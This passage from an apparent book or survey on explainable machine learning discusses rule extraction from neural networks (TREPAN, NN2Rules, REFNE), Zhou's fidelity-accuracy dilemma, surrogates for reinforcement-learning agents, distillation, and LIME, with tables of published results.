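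TREPAN stops splitting a node and assigns it a final answer when the network gives nearly all the cases there the same answer. It keeps generating cases until this is sufficiently certain. Craven and Shavlik required less than a 5% chance that the most common answer covered under 95% of the cases at the node. They also capped the tree at 15 tests so that people could read it.

They tested TREPAN on four problems. The first two were to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients and to identify the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes. The other two were to recognise *promoters*, the short DNA sequences that start a gene's expression (468 examples), and to recognise the stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples). For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard program, to train trees directly on the true outcomes. All the percentages below come from held-out cases.

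| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in tree, TREPAN / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 94.1 | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 85.7 | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 92.4 | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 95.9 | 11.2 / 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were 1.4 to 3 points less accurate than the networks on every problem. They were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every problem, and chance could account for the difference only on the promoters problem. They also had fewer tests than the C4.5 trees, though each test could contain several conditions.

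This is the opposite of Eshbaugh's insurance result, where a formula trained on the actual costs was more accurate than the surrogate. Craven and Shavlik also ran a program that learns M-of-N tests directly from the data, and it did worse than TREPAN on all four problems, so the form of TREPAN's tests can't explain its advantage. The unlimited supply of labelled cases is a more plausible explanation. A formula with a few weights needs little data, but a tree has fewer cases to learn from at each successive branch. Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, built a similar algorithm and found, on an artificial problem, that fidelity and accuracy both rose as the algorithm generated more cases. Dancey's extracted trees could also beat directly trained ones in tests on real data. But Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via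 Rule Extraction*, found their extracted rules only about as accurate as decision trees.

Oddly, the promoter tree matched the truth more often than it matched the network. It was right on 87.6% of the sequences but agreed with the network on only 85.7%. Because there are only two possible answers, the arithmetic of the hundred loans applies. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of sequences, and the accuracies in the table imply that this consists of 8.65% where the network was right and 5.65% where the tree was right. The network was wrong on 9.4% of all sequences, so the tree repeated only about 40% of those errors. By the same calculation, the tree for the congressional votes repeated about 83% of its network's errors.

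### Four criteria at once

The survey by Andrews and colleagues also gave the field its standard way of judging rules. Zhou calls it FACC, after its four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Researchers usually measured fidelity and accuracy as percentages of the test cases. Rules are consistent if retraining the network and extracting rules again produces rules that classify the test cases in the same way. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

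In principle, researchers were supposed to pursue all four criteria together. Zhou still described this as the prevailing framework in 2004, though he thought it incoherent. Craven and Shavlik reported three of the four, measuring comprehensibility by the size of the tree and leaving out consistency.

Some of the criteria conflict. TREPAN's cap of 15 tests keeps the tree readable, but in some domains only a very large tree can match the network closely. Fidelity can also reduce consistency. If two training sessions produce networks that disagree on 5% of cases, perfectly faithful rules from the two networks will disagree on the same 5%, while less faithful rules might agree.

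Fidelity and accuracy seemed compatible, since a close copy of an accurate network should also be accurate. In *The Extraction of Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), Towell and Shavlik wanted extracted rules to have both. They reasoned that if the rules lose the network's advantage in accuracy, it would be simpler to learn rules directly from the data. Rules that don't capture what is in the network also can't be used to find out what it learned.

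### Rules that predicted better than their networks

Towell and Shavlik had already found that rules that did not match a network perfectly could be more accurate than it. In early tests on two DNA problems, the rules that MofN extracted did better on new cases than the networks they came from, and the difference was significant at the 99% level for both problems.

Towell and Shavlik suspected that the networks had *overfitted*, meaning that they had learned coincidences in the training cases that the cruder rules couldn't express. When they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the networks improved and the rules stayed about as accurate as before, so the rules' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation, which is a version of the noise explanation for models of human judges. The rules also lost less accuracy than the networks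 between training cases and new cases, which supports it too.

The 1993 paper also gives figures for how often the rules agreed with the networks. One problem was to find *splice junctions*, the places where a cell cuts surplus material out of a gene's sequence. The rules again did slightly better than the networks on new cases, though the difference could have been due to chance. On the training cases, the rules gave the same answer as the network 93% of the time. They agreed with it 95% of the time when it was right, but only 31% of the time when it was wrong. For promoters, the agreement on wrong answers was 10%.

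These figures look like those of surrogate B from the first section. But the network made few mistakes on the splice-junction training cases. An overall agreement of 93% is only possible if the network was right on roughly 97% of them. The rules got about 5% of those cases wrong, which is more than they could gain even by correcting every network error they didn't repeat. So the rules could only be more accurate than the network on new cases, where the network makes more errors. Low agreement on errors is also weak evidence that the rules filter out coincidences, because a network's errors probably tend to be close calls, which almost any small change would flip.

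MofN also uses the true outcomes to decide which groups of inputs to drop. It checks whether the training cases are still classified correctly, not just whether they are classified as the network classified them. Unlike TREPAN's trees, MofN's rules are therefore partly fitted to the true outcomes, which may explain some of the rules' accuracy.

Other groups also reported extracted rules that predicted better than the network. Zhou lists six such papers from 1993 to 2003, including the 1993 paper by Towell and Shavlik and a workshop paper by Craven and Shavlik. The last of them, *Extracting Symbolic Rules from Trained Neural Network Ensembles* (Zhou, Jiang and Chen, 2003), describes a method called REFNE. It extracts rules from artificial cases labelled by an *ensemble*, a group of networks that vote on each case. Depending on the settings, the rules either followed the ensemble closely but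 were only moderately accurate, or were only moderately faithful but predicted better than the ensemble.

The vote should already have cancelled many of the networks' chance patterns, as averaging did for Goldberg's psychologists, yet REFNE's rules still beat the ensemble. Either the rules gained from something other than filtering out chance patterns, or the networks shared some that the vote couldn't remove, as networks trained on much the same records easily could.

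### The price of complete agreement

Other researchers wanted rules that always agreed with the network. Zhou cites four papers from 1994 to 2000 that concentrated on fidelity alone or claimed to have reached 100%. Such rules are exactly as accurate as the network. They can also be very long, as a more recent method shows.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a network into rules that give the same answer as the network on every possible input. The method is decompositional and handles today's most common type of unit, which outputs zero up to a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The paper's example network judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Putting each combination of colour and size through the weights shows that the network's two inner units both output 1 when the tomato is red and either medium or big,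 and both output 0 otherwise. The last unit answers "ripe" when the two outputs add up to at least 1. The network is therefore equivalent to two rules for "ripe", "red and medium" and "red and big", with "not ripe" for everything else.

NN2Rules works through larger networks layer by layer. It lists the combinations of feature values for which each unit follows a particular linear formula, then merges these lists to find the combinations for the next layer. It handles only categorical features, so the analyst first sorts numbers such as age into bands.

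Lal and Mithal tested it on networks with only nine inner units. They also made a pruned version of each list, keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training case. The table counts the rules for a "yes" answer, since any case they don't cover is a "no". For comparison, it also gives the number of distinct "yes" cases in the training data, which is the number of rules needed to memorise them.

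| Dataset | Rules, full list | Rules to memorise the "yes" cases | Rules, pruned list | Network accuracy | Pruned list accuracy | Pruned list fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 12,802 | 1,793 | 553 | .854 | .851 | .992 |
| Contraceptive use | 2,064 | 344 | 134 | .647 | .654 | .959 |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 6,663 | 242 | .988 | .985 | .985 |
| Acceptable cars | 182 | 414 | 163 | .962 | .942 | .945 |

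The exact list for the income network is about seven times as long as a list that memorises the "yes" cases. Each of its 12,802 rules is simple, but there are too many for anyone to read. The list is long partly because the algorithm considers the features in a fixed order, which breaks some general rules into many narrow ones, and partly because the list covers every combination of features, including those that never occurred in the training data. For the nursery and car networks, the exact lists are much shorter than lists that memorise the "yes" cases, so complete agreement with a network doesn't always require such a long list.

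Pruning the income list removes 96% of its rules and lowers fidelity by less than one point. On the contraception data, the pruned list is slightly more accurate than the network (.654 to .647). The removed rules cover kinds of people who never appeared in the training data, so the network was extrapolating when it predicted "yes" for them. Dropping those predictions did not reduce accuracy here, but the difference is too small to show that it helped. On the other three datasets, pruning made the list less accurate.

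Lal and Mithal also measured fidelity on only the test cases that the network got wrong, because people often use explanations to find out why a model makes mistakes. The pruned nursery list agreed with the network on 98.5% of all test cases but on only 53.1% of its errors. Restoring the 38 missing rules brings agreement on the errors to 100%. For the income network, the pruned list matched 98.2% of the errors, and matching the rest takes another 12,249 rules.

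## Zhou's argument that the two scores serve different goals

The REFNE paper by Zhou and colleagues described one setting that gave faithful rules and another that gave accurate rules, but didn't advise readers which to prefer. A year later, Zhou concluded that the field's four standard criteria couldn't settle the question, because they required high fidelity and high accuracy at once, and that the right setting depends on what someone wants the rules for.

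### The added test case

Zhou measures fidelity as the share of test cases on which the rules match the network, and accuracy as the share on which they match the true answer. Suppose we add a test case that the network gets wrong, such as an applicant whom it predicts will default but who repays, and we can still adjust the rules for that case. Predicting default would match the network but lower the rules' accuracy, while predicting repayment would be correct but lower their fidelity. Zhou calls this the *fidelity-accuracy dilemma*. He adds that if the rules already predict better than the network, trying to make them more faithful may well make them less accurate. At 100% fidelity, the rules can be no more accurate than the network because they make the same predictions on every test case.

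The example proves that no rules can score perfectly on both measures unless the network is always right. It doesn't show how often the conflict arises in practice. Whenever the network is right, agreeing with it improves both scores. Zhou suspected that the severity of the dilemma depends on the amount of training data and the complexity of the task and the network, but he left that question for later work.

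### Extraction using networks and extraction for networks

Zhou blames the dilemma on a confusion about goals. He argues that no learning method is best on every problem, and that people use neural networks because they are the most accurate method on some problems. If another method is more accurate, they should use that one. So people mainly want rule extraction to produce a predictor that is both accurate and readable, and they use the network only as a tool for getting it. Zhou calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks. A lender with this goal will discard the network once she has good rules, so it doesn't matter to her whether the rules agree with it. Zhou would therefore drop fidelity and judge the rules by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility (ACC), which means the lender should choose the more accurate of REFNE's two settings.

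The other goal, which Zhou considers secondary, is to understand how a trained network works. He calls this rule extraction *for* neural networks. The rules have to reproduce the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, and their accuracy doesn't matter. Zhou therefore judges them by fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility (FCC).

Zhou says that someone with this second goal should not want the rules to be more accurate than the network. Suppose a lender's network marks down everyone in one unusual job because of a few chance defaults. Rules that leave this out will predict repayment better. But a compliance officer who reads them will wrongly conclude that the network ignores the applicant's job, when she needed to find out whether it does. Rules that always agreed with the network would be exactly as accurate as it is, so rules that are more accurate must misdescribe it somewhere.

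An experiment with car advertising shows how large the misdescription can be. Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004), in *The Truth is in There*, used makers' advertising spending to predict "good weeks", in which an unusually large share of interviewees named a given make first. Their program, G-REX, breeds short rules by repeated variation and selection. It scored each candidate on agreement with a group of eleven networks, minus a penalty for length. For Hyundai, the winning rule was right in 94% of the 50 test weeks and the networks were right in only 74%. Since a week is either good or not, the rule must have disagreed with the networks in at least 20% of the weeks. It is an excellent forecasting rule and a poor description of the networks, even though G-REX had selected it for fidelity. (Hyundai was the exception. The rules for Volvo and Ford were exactly as accurate as the networks,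 and the rule for Toyota was eight points worse.)

Audits are a clear case of extraction for a model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in copies of models that predict death or dependency in patients. A language model that could only query these copies then built surrogates of them. The researchers compared each surrogate with the flawed copy it imitated. The language model's surrogates differed from the copies by an average of 0.126 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the outcome), compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. If the researchers had scored the surrogates on patients' actual outcomes instead, a surrogate that missed the planted flaw could have scored higher than one that reproduced it.

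Someone who wants to understand a black box also needs to know where the surrogate can be trusted. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) built trees that estimate their own fidelity at each endpoint. One tree imitated a network that predicts whether a molecule will block an enzyme involved in human metabolism. For molecules that dissolve easily in water, the tree estimated its chance of agreeing with the network at 96% to 100%. For another group of molecules the range was 45% to 66%, so the tree hardly explains the network there. The network classified 76.4% of the molecules correctly and the tree 71.8%, but Johansson and colleagues consider both figures less important than explaining some predictions with great certainty, which is the attitude Zhou recommends when the goal is to understand the black box.

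Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction for Learning Interpretable Models*, had the opposite goal. They wanted accurate rules but had too little data to learn them directly, so they used statistical models to generate more training data and learned the rules from the enlarged set. Because the models were a means of getting accurate rules, there was no reason to check whether the rules described the models.

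Zhou's advice to ignore fidelity applies to judging finished rules. Fidelity can still be a good target when building them, as it was for TREPAN, whose trees predicted the outcome better than trees trained directly on the outcome.

### How far apart the scores can be

For problems with two possible answers, a short calculation shows when the dilemma matters. Let A_b be the black box's accuracy, A_s the surrogate's accuracy, F the surrogate's fidelity, and q the share of the two models' disagreements that fall on cases the black box gets wrong.

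As in the example of the hundred loans, the surrogate gains wherever it departs from a wrong answer and loses wherever it departs from a right one. The gains come to (1 − F)q and the losses to (1 − F)(1 − q), so

A_s = A_b + (1 − F)q − (1 − F)(1 − q) = A_b + (1 − F)(2q − 1)

For surrogate A in that example, q is 1/5 and the formula gives an accuracy of 0.90 + 0.05 × (−0.6) = 0.87. For surrogate B, q is 8/12 and the formula gives 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.333 = 0.94. Both results match the earlier count.

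A surrogate is therefore more accurate than its black box when the black box is wrong in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. For any value of q, their accuracies can't differ by more than 1 − F.

The box's error rate sets a second limit. A surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can differ only because of cases the box gets wrong, since on all the others agreeing with the box is the same as being right. The two scores can therefore differ by at most the box's error rate, 1 − A_b. If the box is wrong on 2% of cases and a surrogate disagrees with it on 10%, the surrogate's accuracy must lie between 88% and 92%, well below the box's 98%. Making that surrogate more faithful would almost certainly make it more accurate too. The scores can differ widely only if fidelity is fairly low and the box makes a fair number of mistakes.

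In their main experiment, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl trained networks on 25 two-class datasets, extracted an ordinary decision tree from each network, and measured everything on held-out cases. The table shows the average and the results for five of the datasets. The last column follows from the other three by the formula above.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
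| Average of all 25 | .806 | .779 | .883 | .38 |
| Blood donors | .749 | .746 | .975 | .44 |
| German credit | .649 | .647 | .823 | .49 |
| Software defects (pc1req) | .683 | .691 | .853 | .53 |
| Sonar echoes | .841 | .717 | .715 | .28 |
| Tic-tac-toe positions | .981 | .913 | .912 | .11 |

The trees were more accurate than their networks on 6 of the 25 datasets, always by less than one percentage point. On average, they disagreed with the networks on 11.7% of cases, made up of 4.5% where the network was wrong and 7.2% where it was right. The networks were wrong on 19.4% of all cases, so q would have been about .19 if the disagreements had fallen at random, but it was .38. The trees were more likely to disagree with the networks where the networks were wrong, but not often enough to be more accurate on average.

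The blood donor tree agreed with its network on almost every case and was almost exactly as accurate. The German credit tree was also about as accurate as its network, but it disagreed with the network on nearly 18% of applicants, correcting about as many mistakes as it introduced. Someone who saw only the two accuracies might mistake it for a close copy. The tic-tac-toe network made almost no mistakes for its tree to correct, so the tree's fidelity and accuracy are nearly equal.

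These figures also suggest that Zhou's dilemma accounts for less than half of the disagreement between ordinary surrogates and their networks. The network was right and the tree wrong on 7.2 points of the disagreement, and correcting those errors would raise both scores. In the loan example, surrogate B wrongly departs from the box on 4 loans, and correcting them would bring it to 92% fidelity and 98% accuracy. Each further point of fidelity must lower accuracy by a point only once the surrogate is right wherever the box is right.

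In practice, nobody can correct a small tree case by case. In a tree with only 15 tests, a test that reproduces one of the network's quirks takes the place of one that might help predict the outcome. So the choice of target can matter well before a gain in one score requires a loss in the other, and it matters more for smaller trees.

With three or more possible answers, a surrogate and the black box can give different wrong answers, so the formula gives only the highest accuracy the surrogate could have. The formula doesn't hold for numerical forecasts, such as those in Eshbaugh's insurance experiment.

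### Agents that act in an environment

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, extended Zhou's argument to agents, which are programs that act repeatedly in an environment, such as game players and driving controllers. An agent observes the current *state*, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and chooses an action, which helps determine the next state. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its *return*, the total reward it collects over a whole run. A surrogate for an agent is usually a decision tree that maps each state to an action.

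Accuracy has no direct equivalent here. A borrower either repays or defaults, but nobody can look up the correct acceleration for a car at a given moment, because many sequences of actions can work equally well. Bewley's nearest substitute is the surrogate's average return when it controls the car itself.

Fidelity also becomes ambiguous, because the analyst has to choose the states in which to compare the surrogate with the agent. Burger includes the set of cases in the definition of fidelity for this reason, and notes that it need not be the set used to build the surrogate. The states that the agent visits can differ greatly from those that the surrogate reaches when it acts on its own. Suppose a surrogate driver copies the agent almost perfectly in the middle of the lane but makes one small error and drifts towards the kerb. The agent never drove there, so the surrogate has no examples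 to follow, makes a bigger error and drifts further. A comparison in the states that the agent visits will miss most of this.

Bewley lists several measures that look alike and can disagree. B stands for the black-box agent and W for the readable "white box" surrogate.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| F_B | How often their actions agree, in states that the agent visits |
| F_W | How often their actions agree, in states that the surrogate visits when it is in control |
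| F_interesting | How often their actions agree, in states that the analyst selects, such as those that most affect the return |
| V_W | The surrogate's average return |
| Gap between V_W and V_B | How far the surrogate's average return is from the agent's |
| Δ | How much they differ in how often they meet each combination of state and action |

A small gap in return doesn't mean that the surrogate and the agent behave alike, because very different strategies can earn the same reward. If Δ is zero, the two are identical and match perfectly on every other comparison. A tree small enough to read will rarely reach zero, though, and reducing Δ only partway doesn't guarantee an improvement in either fidelity or return.

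Bewley complains that researchers often train a surrogate for one of these measures and evaluate it on another. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) trained trees to imitate a network that plays a Mario game. By Bewley's account, they trained the trees for F_B but evaluated them by the reward they earned when playing. As the trees grew, the reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and going from six levels to seven, which doubled the size of the tree, brought no improvement. Bewley takes this as clearly showing that fidelity and return differ. The example would be clearer if he also showed that fidelity kept rising between six levels and seven, since otherwise both scores may have levelled off together.

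Zhou's second case is his own. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) trained decision trees to copy two hand-written driving controllers in a traffic simulator with eleven vehicles. One controller was a decision tree with 39 endpoints, so a tree could in principle copy it exactly. No finite tree could copy the other exactly, and agreement with it stopped rising at about 97.5%. They grew a very large tree for each controller, cut it back in stages, and let trees of different sizes drive.

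Bewley reports that medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest ones, even though the largest matched more than 99.9% of the controller's actions on new cases. That figure can only apply to the controller that was itself a tree. Bewley, Lawry and Richards weren't sure why the medium-sized trees did better, but suggested that trees with fewer endpoints may change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly. For the controller that was itself a tree, the trees averaged only one or two failures in 100 runs, counting both collisions and traffic jams, so the difference may reflect only a few crashes.

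More recent experiments contain larger reversals. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, imitated agents that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. For one agent, a decision tree agreed with it in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the agent's return. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the most probable one, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's return. This agent was one of the weaker ones they trained, so it left room for improvement. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a surrogate with 82.9% fidelity played Ms. Pac-Man badly, while one with 54.7% fidelity did well at another game, RoadRunner.

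Surrogates that clearly beat their agents seem to be uncommon. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares decision trees with the agents they imitate on ten tasks. On one version of the landing task, the tree scored 233 and its agent 149. The trees matched their agents on two tasks and scored lower on the other seven, in one case by 5,023 to 8,898.

Qian and colleagues concluded from their results that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. By Bewley's reasoning, that is right if the logistic regression is going to land the spacecraft. If it is supposed to explain the agent, its doubled return is a warning, because it lands so much better by doing something the agent doesn't do. Bewley says that a surrogate built to explain an agent is a scientific instrument for studying it and should never be deployed in the environment. He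 compares deploying one to fielding sports analytics software in a football match.

He also warns against the opposite mistake of treating a tree built to perform well as evidence about the agent. VIPER, a method from 2018, trains a tree to agree with the agent in the states the tree itself visits. This is a sensible way to build a tree that will replace the agent, and VIPER's inventors proved that their trees had certain stability and robustness properties. Those proofs may not carry over to the original agent, which may visit quite different states.

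### Whether a compromise makes sense

Bewley writes that there is "no coherent halfway point" between the two goals and attributes the same view to Zhou. Researchers have only partly followed them. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) accepts Zhou's distinction and notes that related methods report accuracy but neglect fidelity. But the 2023 review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues still lists fidelity and accuracy together as measures of the quality of extracted rules.

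The simplest compromise is a weighted average of the two scores. In the loan example, surrogate A has 95% fidelity and 87% accuracy, and surrogate B has 88% fidelity and 94% accuracy. With equal weights, both score 91%, even though A copies nine of the black box's ten mistakes and B corrects eight of them.

Changing the weights doesn't produce a middle position either. Suppose fidelity has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w. On a case that the black box gets wrong, copying the mistake scores w and correcting it scores 1 − w. The ideal surrogate therefore copies every mistake if w is more than a half and corrects every mistake if w is less than a half. For two-answer problems, choosing a weight amounts to choosing one of Zhou's two goals. Limiting the size of the tree can produce a surrogate in between, because there may be no tree within the limit that reaches either extreme, but it isn't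 obvious what such a tree would be good for.

G-REX allows this kind of blend. Johansson, König and Niklasson write that its scoring formula could include fidelity, brevity and accuracy on a separate set of cases, and they present this flexibility as an advantage. But in the advertising experiments, they rewarded only fidelity and brevity.

Zhou's argument against optimising a blend of the two scores doesn't apply to reporting both. A reader who also knows the black box's accuracy can use the formula to work out what share of the box's errors the surrogate repeats, which neither score reveals alone. For the 25 datasets above, that share is about 77%. *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (2020) reports both scores and suggests that fidelity may matter more, because it ensures that the extracted model reflects what the network learned. This is Zhou's argument for FCC,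 though the paper keeps accuracy as background information.

A better defence of using both scores comes from work on agents. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues extract rules from an agent and then refine them to perform well in the environment, so that the rules explain a valid policy and not a degenerate one. Rules that match 95% of an agent's actions but lead off a cliff that the agent avoids have missed something essential about the agent. A poor return is therefore evidence of poor fidelity in the states that matter, which F_B can easily overlook. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) uses return in a similar way. It compares a tree's commands with those of the balancing controller that the tree imitates, and also checks over 50 runs that the tree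 matches the controller's overall performance.

This argument supports checking that the surrogate's return is close to the original agent's, but not pushing the surrogate's return as high as possible. If the original agent falls off the cliff one time in ten, a surrogate that never falls explains it badly, and refining the rules further towards a high return would make the explanation worse. A large gap between the returns can reveal a bad explanation, but equal returns don't prove that the rules are right, for the reason Bewley gives.

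People who replace a black box may also have a reason to care about fidelity. *When stakes are high* (2020) describes a readable insurance pricing formula, built to imitate a more complex model and replace it in production. On the paper's measure of prediction error, the formula was on average 0.64% worse than the complex model across six datasets. On Zhou's account, only this comparison of accuracy should matter, but the paper measures fidelity too. An insurer could well want to know the fidelity, because if the old model already sets customers' premiums, every disagreement is a price change that someone has to explain to a customer, even when the new price is better. If the insurer can put a cost on both price changes and bad forecasts, it can add the two costs, which gives a blend of the two scores a clear meaning. Fidelity here serves continuity, a goal outside Zhou's two, so the claim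 that nobody ever needs a compromise is too strong. The claim still holds for explanation, since a formula may change few prices because of its limited size and reveal little about how the old model worked.

Other researchers avoid the dilemma by changing the black box. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) trains a network and a linear surrogate together, so that the network learns to predict well and be easy to imitate. The method scores the network on accuracy and the surrogate on fidelity, so neither model has to serve both goals. But the network may have to give up some accuracy to stay close to a linear formula.

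*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes hybrid models, in which readable rules decide some cases and pass the rest to a black box. Their designers balance accuracy, the complexity of the rules, and the share of cases that the rules handle. On any single case, the system still follows Zhou's division. If the rules reject an applicant, the applicant can read the actual reason, and fidelity doesn't apply because no black box made the decision. If the rules pass the applicant on, the black box decides, and the rules don't explain its decision.

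## Distillation, LIME and SHAP: explanations treated as models, 2006 to 2018

In 2006, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil copied black boxes for a more practical reason than wanting to read them. Large ensembles predict well but can be too slow and expensive to run for many users. So they ran unlabelled cases through an ensemble, recorded its scores, and trained one small neural network to reproduce them. They called this *model compression*. The small networks had a thousand times fewer adjustable numbers than the ensembles and were often just as accurate, according to Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*

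TREPAN had used much the same procedure a decade earlier, with a decision tree as the copy. In model compression the copy is a small neural network, which is hardly easier to read than a large one, so it doesn't explain the original model. Users of model compression imitate the original only to get accurate predictions. The procedure is now usually called *distillation*, and the original model and the copy are called the *teacher* and the *student*.

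### What a teacher adds to the labels

Ba and Caruana showed that a model can learn more from another model's guesses than from the right answers. They used 1.1 million short slices of recorded speech, and the task was to recognise *phonemes*, the basic sounds of a language. They trained some shallow networks, which have a single main layer of units, on the correct labels, and others only on the outputs of an ensemble of nine deeper networks for the same recordings.

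| Model | Trained on | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow network, 8,000 units | Correct labels | 23.1% |
| Shallow network, 8,000 units | Ensemble's outputs | 21.6% |
| Shallow network, 400,000 units | Correct labels | 23.6% |
| Shallow network, 400,000 units | Ensemble's outputs | 20.0% |
| Ensemble of nine deeper networks | Correct labels | 18.5% |

TREPAN probably did better than ordinary trees because it had an unlimited supply of extra cases. There were no extra cases here, so the outputs must have been better training material than the labels.

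One reason is that the teacher's outputs are graded. Suppose ten loan applicants have identical records and three of them default. A student that sees only one of the ten labels gets either a 0 or a 1. A good teacher gives each applicant a risk of about 0.3, so the student can learn the risk from one case instead of many. Ba and Caruana add that a teacher may reduce the effect of wrong labels (software had mislabeled some of the phonemes) and replace complicated patterns with simpler ones. They think all this helps keep the student from overfitting.

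When there are more than two possible answers, the teacher's outputs also show which wrong answers are nearly right, information that the correct label alone does not contain. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good network will rarely mistake it for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

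The difficulty is that a confident teacher gives the wrong answers such tiny probabilities that they barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities. A network first computes a raw score z for each answer and then converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T, the *temperature*, is normally 1. Suppose the raw scores are 10 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.000006. At T = 5 they are 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07, so the student can learn from the ranking of the wrong answers. The student trains at the same high temperature but makes predictions at T = 1.

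Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's softened outputs, it made 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted how readily it answered "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the adjustment using the test images, which inflates the result. The smaller network could only have learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

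The effect was also large for a speech model trained on little data. Trained on the labels of 3% of the recordings, the model had an accuracy of about 44.5%. Trained on the teacher's softened outputs for the same 3%, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on all the labels. The teacher had been trained on all the recordings, so its outputs carried information from the other 97%.

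*A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) also found that small networks reach higher accuracy when trained on a teacher's graded outputs than on labels, and that the gap grows as the task gets harder. However, *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that there is no point in distilling a teacher that is too accurate and too confident, because its outputs look like ordinary labels.

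Hinton and colleagues got their best results by training the student on a mixture of the teacher's outputs and the correct labels, with a much lower weight on the labels. A small student can't match its teacher exactly, and they found it helps if the student errs towards the correct answer. Zhou objected to blending the two targets when judging rules, but Hinton and colleagues used the blend only for training, and their goal was still accuracy. Training an explanation this way would hide some of the black box's mistakes.

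The word "distillation" now covers both replacing a model and explaining it. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) lists it as a class of explanation methods in which a readable model imitates a network, and calls it a "myth" that the copy must perform worse than the original. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes that a student model can even outperform a teacher of the same design. By Zhou's reasoning, such a student is a good replacement for the teacher but may mislead someone who wants to understand the teacher, because the two must differ on some inputs.

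### LIME: a small model around one prediction

By the 2010s, many networks were too complicated for any short set of rules to match on every input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed explaining one prediction at a time. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), needs no access to the black box's internals.

Suppose the black box reads posts from internet discussion groups and estimates the probability that each comes from a group about atheism, as opposed to Christianity. To explain its output for one post, LIME goes through five steps:

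1. It describes the post by its words, with a 1 for each word that is present.
2. It makes thousands of copies of the post, each with a random selection of words deleted (a 0 in place of the 1).
3. It runs every copy through the black box and records the probability.
4. It gives each copy a weight that falls as the copy gets less similar to the original post.
5. It selects a few words, perhaps ten, and fits a weighted sum of them to the recorded probabilities.

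LIME explains the classification of a text with a short list of words, each with a number for how strongly it pushed the prediction towards one group or the other. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of the image instead of deleting words.

Write b for the black box, g for the small formula, z for an altered copy and z′ for its list of 1s and 0s. LIME looks for the formula that minimises

Σ π(z) · (b(z) − g(z′))²

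while using no more than the permitted number of words. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The *width* σ sets how quickly the weights fall off.

This expression does not include the true outcome, and it could hardly do so, since a post with half its words missing has no true group and an invented applicant has no loan to repay. Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity an "essential criterion" for explanations, meaning that an explanation must match the black box's behaviour near the case being explained. They add that a feature that matters near one case may not matter near others.

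"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested faithfulness mainly on readable models trained to judge product reviews. Each prediction used at most ten words, and LIME found over 90% of them. This test goes beyond matching outputs and comes close to measuring internal fidelity, but researchers can only run it on models they can already read.

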